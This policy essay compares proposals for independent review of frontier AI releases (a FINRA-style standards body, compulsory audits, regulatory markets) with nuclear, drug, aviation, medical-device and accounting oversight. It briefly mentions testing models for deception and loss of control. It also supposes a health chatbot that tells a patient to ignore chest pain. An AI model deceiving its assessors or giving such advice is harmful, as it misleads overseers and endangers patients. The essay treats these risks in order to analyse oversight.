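Somebody has to write the criteria for releasing an AI system like Mythos, apply them, and deal with companies that ignore them. In most dangerous industries, a regulator does this. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving much of the job to a new body of technical experts.

### The standards body

Hassabis takes the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, licenses them and watches the markets for manipulation. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

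Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a similar body for AI. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models and test those models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. It would update the tests perhaps every three months, and eventually write secret ones that developers couldn't train for. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved.

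At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would cover foreign and open models but exempt models below the frontier. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

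Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were robust enough to become compulsory, or who would set the pass mark. Deciding how much help with a cyberattack is too much means choosing an acceptable risk for everyone, and the only board members he mentions are technical experts and open-source representatives. Setting a pass mark would immediately raise the question of what values people want to live by. Hassabis writes that technologists alone shouldn't settle that question, but he treats it as one for after the technical problems are solved.

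FINRA also has much more legal backing than the review body would have in the voluntary stage of this plan. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA can fine its members or bar them from the business, but the SEC has to approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. In November 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

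Hassabis had spent months briefing the government and rival companies and wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that within three days of the essay, the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

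The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but by the end of September they were reportedly planning their own "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Without a government agency above it, such a body would resemble FINRA without the SEC. It could bind only companies that agreed to join, and they could leave if they failed a test. Competitors that agreed to slow down might also break antitrust law.

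Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a scheme that would give government more power. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo compulsory outside audits for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If models fall short, Amodei says, their release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", as quoted by Coin Insider. He bases the scheme on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has a mixed record with outside expertise.

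### Private regulators with public targets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose instead that several private regulators compete for business. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn their aims into detailed requirements for AI, and that industry bodies have the skill but nobody elected them to trade safety against innovation.

Under their scheme, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve that outcome. Every company in the industry has to hire one. The regulator writes detailed rules, monitors the company and penalises violations, while the government audits the regulator against the target.

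This division suits release decisions because the government decides how much risk is acceptable and technical experts have the job of meeting that standard. It also avoids relying on one body's tests. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market, but the scheme would give Anthropic less freedom than it has now.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who enforces it | What the state keeps |
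|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | The standards body | Nobody | Federal oversight and a role in national security tests |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | The standards body | The body's tests, backed by law | The same, and the law that makes a pass compulsory |
| The companies' own authority | The authority | The authority, by agreement with its members | Its ordinary powers |
| Hadfield and Clark | Government sets outcomes, and private regulators write the details | Licensed private regulators | Targets, licences and audits of the private regulators |

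The obvious danger of regulatory markets is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, an early version of the proposal from 2020, lets companies switch regulators. The regulators could compete by finding cheaper ways to monitor companies, for example, but they aren't supposed to compete on how well they achieve public goals. A regulator that attracted customers by missing violations would lose its licence. Gujarat's auditors kept missing violations until someone else measured the pollution again, so this safeguard depends on the government auditing the regulators.

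*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. Paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies learn how closely each regulator looks and behave just well enough to pass. The regulator then earns nothing by looking harder. A better rule is to pay regulators unless the government finds they missed something they should have caught.

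Even this rule can fail when dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a private regulator receives $2 million for a review and could save $300,000 by doing it carelessly. If half of the companies have a flaw that a careless review would miss, the government can make carelessness unprofitable by rechecking just over 30% of reviews, because at 30% the regulator's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $300,000. But if only one company in 20 has such a flaw, the expected loss is at most $100,000 even if the government rechecks every review, so carelessness is still profitable. For rare catastrophes, the government therefore needs penalties much larger than the fee and enough expertise of its own to find what the private regulator missed.

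### How nuclear plants review each other

The best-known success of review by peers is in American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which was running by the end of that year without a new law.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of some 20 people, including experienced operators from other plants, to each plant for roughly two weeks. They watch people work in the control room and on repairs, interview staff, and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which are meant to describe excellent practice rather than the legal minimum. They then present their criticisms to the company's chief executive and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The company has to respond with a plan, and the next team checks whether it worked.

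INPO can't shut a plant or fine its owner. Its reviews carry weight for other reasons.

American nuclear plants have a financial reason to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's peer-review body. The Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any of them, once the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. Each owner could owe more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, argues that after Three Mile Island the owners realised they were in effect each other's insurers. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney thinks a plant outside it would find it almost impossible to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.

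INPO also uses embarrassment. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees describes closed meetings where INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives every plant's grade by name. An executive with a bad grade had to sit among peers who knew exactly what it meant and who might have to pay for an accident at that executive's plant.

The last is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. Rees shows how much this power mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company's directors that its leadership had to change, and its chairman and president soon left. INPO had understood the problem before the NRC acted, but the company didn't respond until the shutdown forced it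 to.

Rees considers the system a surprising success, and the shutdown data are consistent with that view. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and around one a year by the mid-1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption.

There is also evidence on the other side. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, accused the NRC of letting known safety problems drag on for years and concluded that the industry couldn't be trusted to regulate itself. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage, which suggests that two groups of experts who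 trust each other can both become less careful.

INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential. This probably makes staff more candid, but people who live near a plant have to trust the NRC to tell them if something is wrong. The two organisations still work closely, and together prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the United States submitted to other countries for peer review under a nuclear safety treaty.

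### When officials overrule the experts

American drug regulation gives outside experts a more public role and less influence over daily practice. According to Tech Policy Press, drug companies must run their trials under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets. For difficult cases, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside doctors, statisticians and others for its opinion. The members read the evidence, question the company and the FDA's staff in a public meeting, and vote. The FDA then makes the decision and doesn't have to follow the vote.

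Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared the recommendations of FDA advisory committees from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's decisions. The FDA disagreed with 22% of the recommendations, and in three quarters of these cases it was stricter than the committee. A later study by Daniel Daval and colleagues, covering 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of votes. The agency approved 97% of new drugs that a committee had supported, but also a third of those a committee had opposed. The studies' results seem to differ on which side is stricter, probably partly because the FDA can reject a drug at first and approve it years later, so the result depends on how long researchers follow each drug.

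Officials therefore usually follow the experts, but disagree often enough that the decision is really theirs.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows what a public vote can and can't do. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, the FDA asked its committee whether the more favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

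The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, but for a different reason. The drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the FDA judged that this was reasonably likely to help them. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument, and three members resigned.

An official could defend approval by arguing that people with a fatal illness may reasonably accept weaker evidence. That is a governance judgement that a committee of neurologists has no special right to make. But whether removing amyloid slows the disease is a scientific question, and the FDA avoided an expert vote on it. A rule that lets officials overrule experts on values should also stop them from changing the scientific argument after the expert review has ended.

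The committee's vote still had consequences because it was public. Doctors, insurers and Congress could see that the FDA had gone against it. In April 2022, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. If the vote had been confidential, Medicare would have found it much harder to justify that restriction. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

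### Three failures

#### Boeing and the FAA

The FAA has long let employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf, because the makers know their planes best. Boeing chose and paid the people who did this work on its 737 MAX.

During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight software much more power to push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. FAA officials did not fully understand the change. In an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay Boeing judged could be catastrophic. According to a 2020 investigation by a House committee, some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this result, but none told the agency. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

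These reviewers had access and technical skill, but they depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the plane, but it relied on Boeing's employees to identify any reasons to refuse. Leaving the final decision with a public official doesn't achieve much if everything the official knows comes from the company. Amodei's comparison with aviation is therefore a good argument for the power to block a release, but it also shows the danger of relying on the company for expertise.

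#### The breast implants

PIP, a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Several hundred thousand women received its implants. European rules required an outside body to certify PIP's quality system. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved the system from 1997 until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

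TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and the records of buying it. The auditors examined documents and procedures, but not the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued, argued that the auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that such bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, unless there were signs that something was wrong. The court read the rule sensibly, but the rule was much too weak, because a company committing fraud will try to hide the signs. The European Union has since made unannounced visits compulsory.

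An AI developer could deceive an assessor, for example by leaving a training run out of its records. Nobody has shown that a leading developer has done this, but an assessor who works from a list of files the company has prepared is in much the same position as an inspector who announces a visit in advance.

#### The auditors who reviewed each other

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Andersen had approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. An auditor who upset Enron could therefore cost the firm much more than an audit fee.

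By the time Enron went bankrupt, American accounting firms had been peer reviewing each other's work for about 25 years, and no major firm had ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report within weeks of the bankruptcy, but its review didn't cover the Enron audit. Each firm knew that if it criticised a rival, that rival might be its next reviewer.

In nuclear power, executives also judged their peers, but they had a strong reason to be harsh because an accident at one company would hurt them all. Andersen's rivals lost little when it failed, and some of them gained its clients.

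Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. The SEC appoints the board's members, and the board inspects the largest firms every year. Congress also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. In 2023, inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined. The board deliberately picks risky audits, so the figure exaggerates how common poor work is. But it is very different from the old system's 25 years without a single failure, and the inspectors had no accounting firm of their own to protect.

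### Where AI stands

These cases suggest eight conditions that help expert review to protect the public.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay for each other's accidents | Nuclear plants had to, accounting firms didn't | No shared insurance |
| Companies can show their methods to peers | Nuclear plants | Rivals guard their methods closely |
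| Reviewers have an agreed standard | Nuclear plants and drug trials | Few agreed standards, and tests go out of date within months |
| Reviewers can look for themselves without notice | PIP | More access at some companies, but the companies grant it |
| The company can't reward or dismiss the reviewer | Boeing and Enron | Developers choose their assessors and pay some of them |
| The public can see the advice | Aducanumab | Some reviews are public, with redactions |
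| Someone else can stop the product | The NRC and the FDA | The European Commission can, but no American agency has a clear power to |
| Someone inspects the reviewers | Accounting after 2002 | No routine inspections |

Nuclear power had an unusual advantage in the first two rows. Its plants used similar technology, had few secrets, and mostly served their own regions, so owners didn't lose customers by helping other plants. AI developers sell similar products to the same people. Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models. These companies have the skill to do the testing well, but a company would have to show its rivals more as the tests got deeper. This is a good reason to use outside assessors for AI, even though INPO did well with experts from other plants.

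A law could create some of the shared interest that AI developers lack. Suppose five developers had to split equally any damage from a catastrophic accident above a set amount. If the damage exceeded that amount by $10 billion, each would owe $2 billion, including the four that did not cause the accident. They might then insist on strict reviews as a condition of membership in the review body. The scheme would need careful design because the Price-Anderson Act, which shares liability among nuclear operators in a similar way, also limits the industry's total liability, and a low limit would leave victims to bear the rest.

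Ordinary insurance can't yet do the same job. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification could provide one. INPO's reviews had force partly because insurers relied on them, but AI insurers can't play that role until reliable reviews exist.

The fifth condition would be easier to meet. More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay never depends on their findings. Enron's auditor would have failed the second requirement, and Accenture may fail it at Anthropic. The signatories also want companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree, which would make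 it harder for one lenient reviewer to decide the outcome.

These conditions don't deal with who picks the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. That organisation could also assign them.

### A scheme that protects the companies

A review scheme can meet most of these conditions and still examine the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed scheme could overlook the main ways that harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people."

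An audit can easily leave a patient worse off than no audit would, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a health chatbot passes an audit that covers cyberattacks and biological weapons but not medical advice, and the company advertises that independent experts have approved the chatbot's safety. If the chatbot tells a patient to ignore chest pain and the patient sues, the company's lawyers can present the audit certificate as evidence of reasonable care.

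CDT considers New York's law on hiring tools too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Hassabis's plan is also narrow, because its tests would concentrate on catastrophic risks. CDT notes that most of the industry's proposals share this focus and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). CDT also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford to follow but new competitors can't. Exempting models below the frontier would protect a small developer only until it built a model good enough to compete.

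Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's work on AI governance and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She listed several things that have to accompany the tests:

- standards for measuring what the tests are supposed to measure;
- a way to tell the relevant people outside the company when a model fails;
- a requirement to fix the problem;
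- a clear division of responsibilities, so that the review doesn't become a box to tick.

INPO had nearly all of these by the end of the 1980s, but it reported problems to its members and the NRC rather than to the public. The companies' planned authority could write measurement standards and divide responsibilities without a new law. It could also require members to fix their models, but a member that refused could leave, and then only a government could require the fix. The Belfer Center's count of public responses to serious findings suggests that the power to require fixes is the part most likely to be missing.

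### The cost of waiting

A supporter of Hassabis's plan can reply that the current alternative is mostly voluntary promises, not a capable regulator, and that building an expert public agency could take years. INPO was operating nine months after Three Mile Island. A body that pays industry salaries could hire people a government can't, and its tests could already be working by the time Congress was ready to make them compulsory.

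Improvised regulation also has drawbacks. The think tank Third Way, which wants compulsory review before release, argues that unpredictable, politicised decisions would slow innovation and damage public trust, and might even let more dangerous models through. Developers would probably prefer a published test, even a hard one, to guessing at the White House's changing demands.

The reply is convincing as long as the expert body doesn't delay the regulator. Suppose one dangerous model appears each year. The expert body takes a year to build and then catches half of them, while a regulator takes three years and then catches 80%. Over ten years, the body alone would catch 4.5 models on average, and the regulator alone would catch 5.6. If the body reviewed models until the regulator was ready, they would catch 6.6 together. Creating the body is therefore better than waiting if the regulator still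 arrives on time, but worse if politicians decide the problem is solved and never create a regulator.

Peer review among the big accounting firms helped them argue for a quarter of a century that they didn't need a public inspector, and Congress created one only after Enron and other companies had collapsed. To make a similar delay less likely in AI, a law could recognise the AI standards body for only three years. After that, its tests would lose their official status unless a public agency had adopted them, set the pass marks itself and hired enough experts to repeat some of the reviews.
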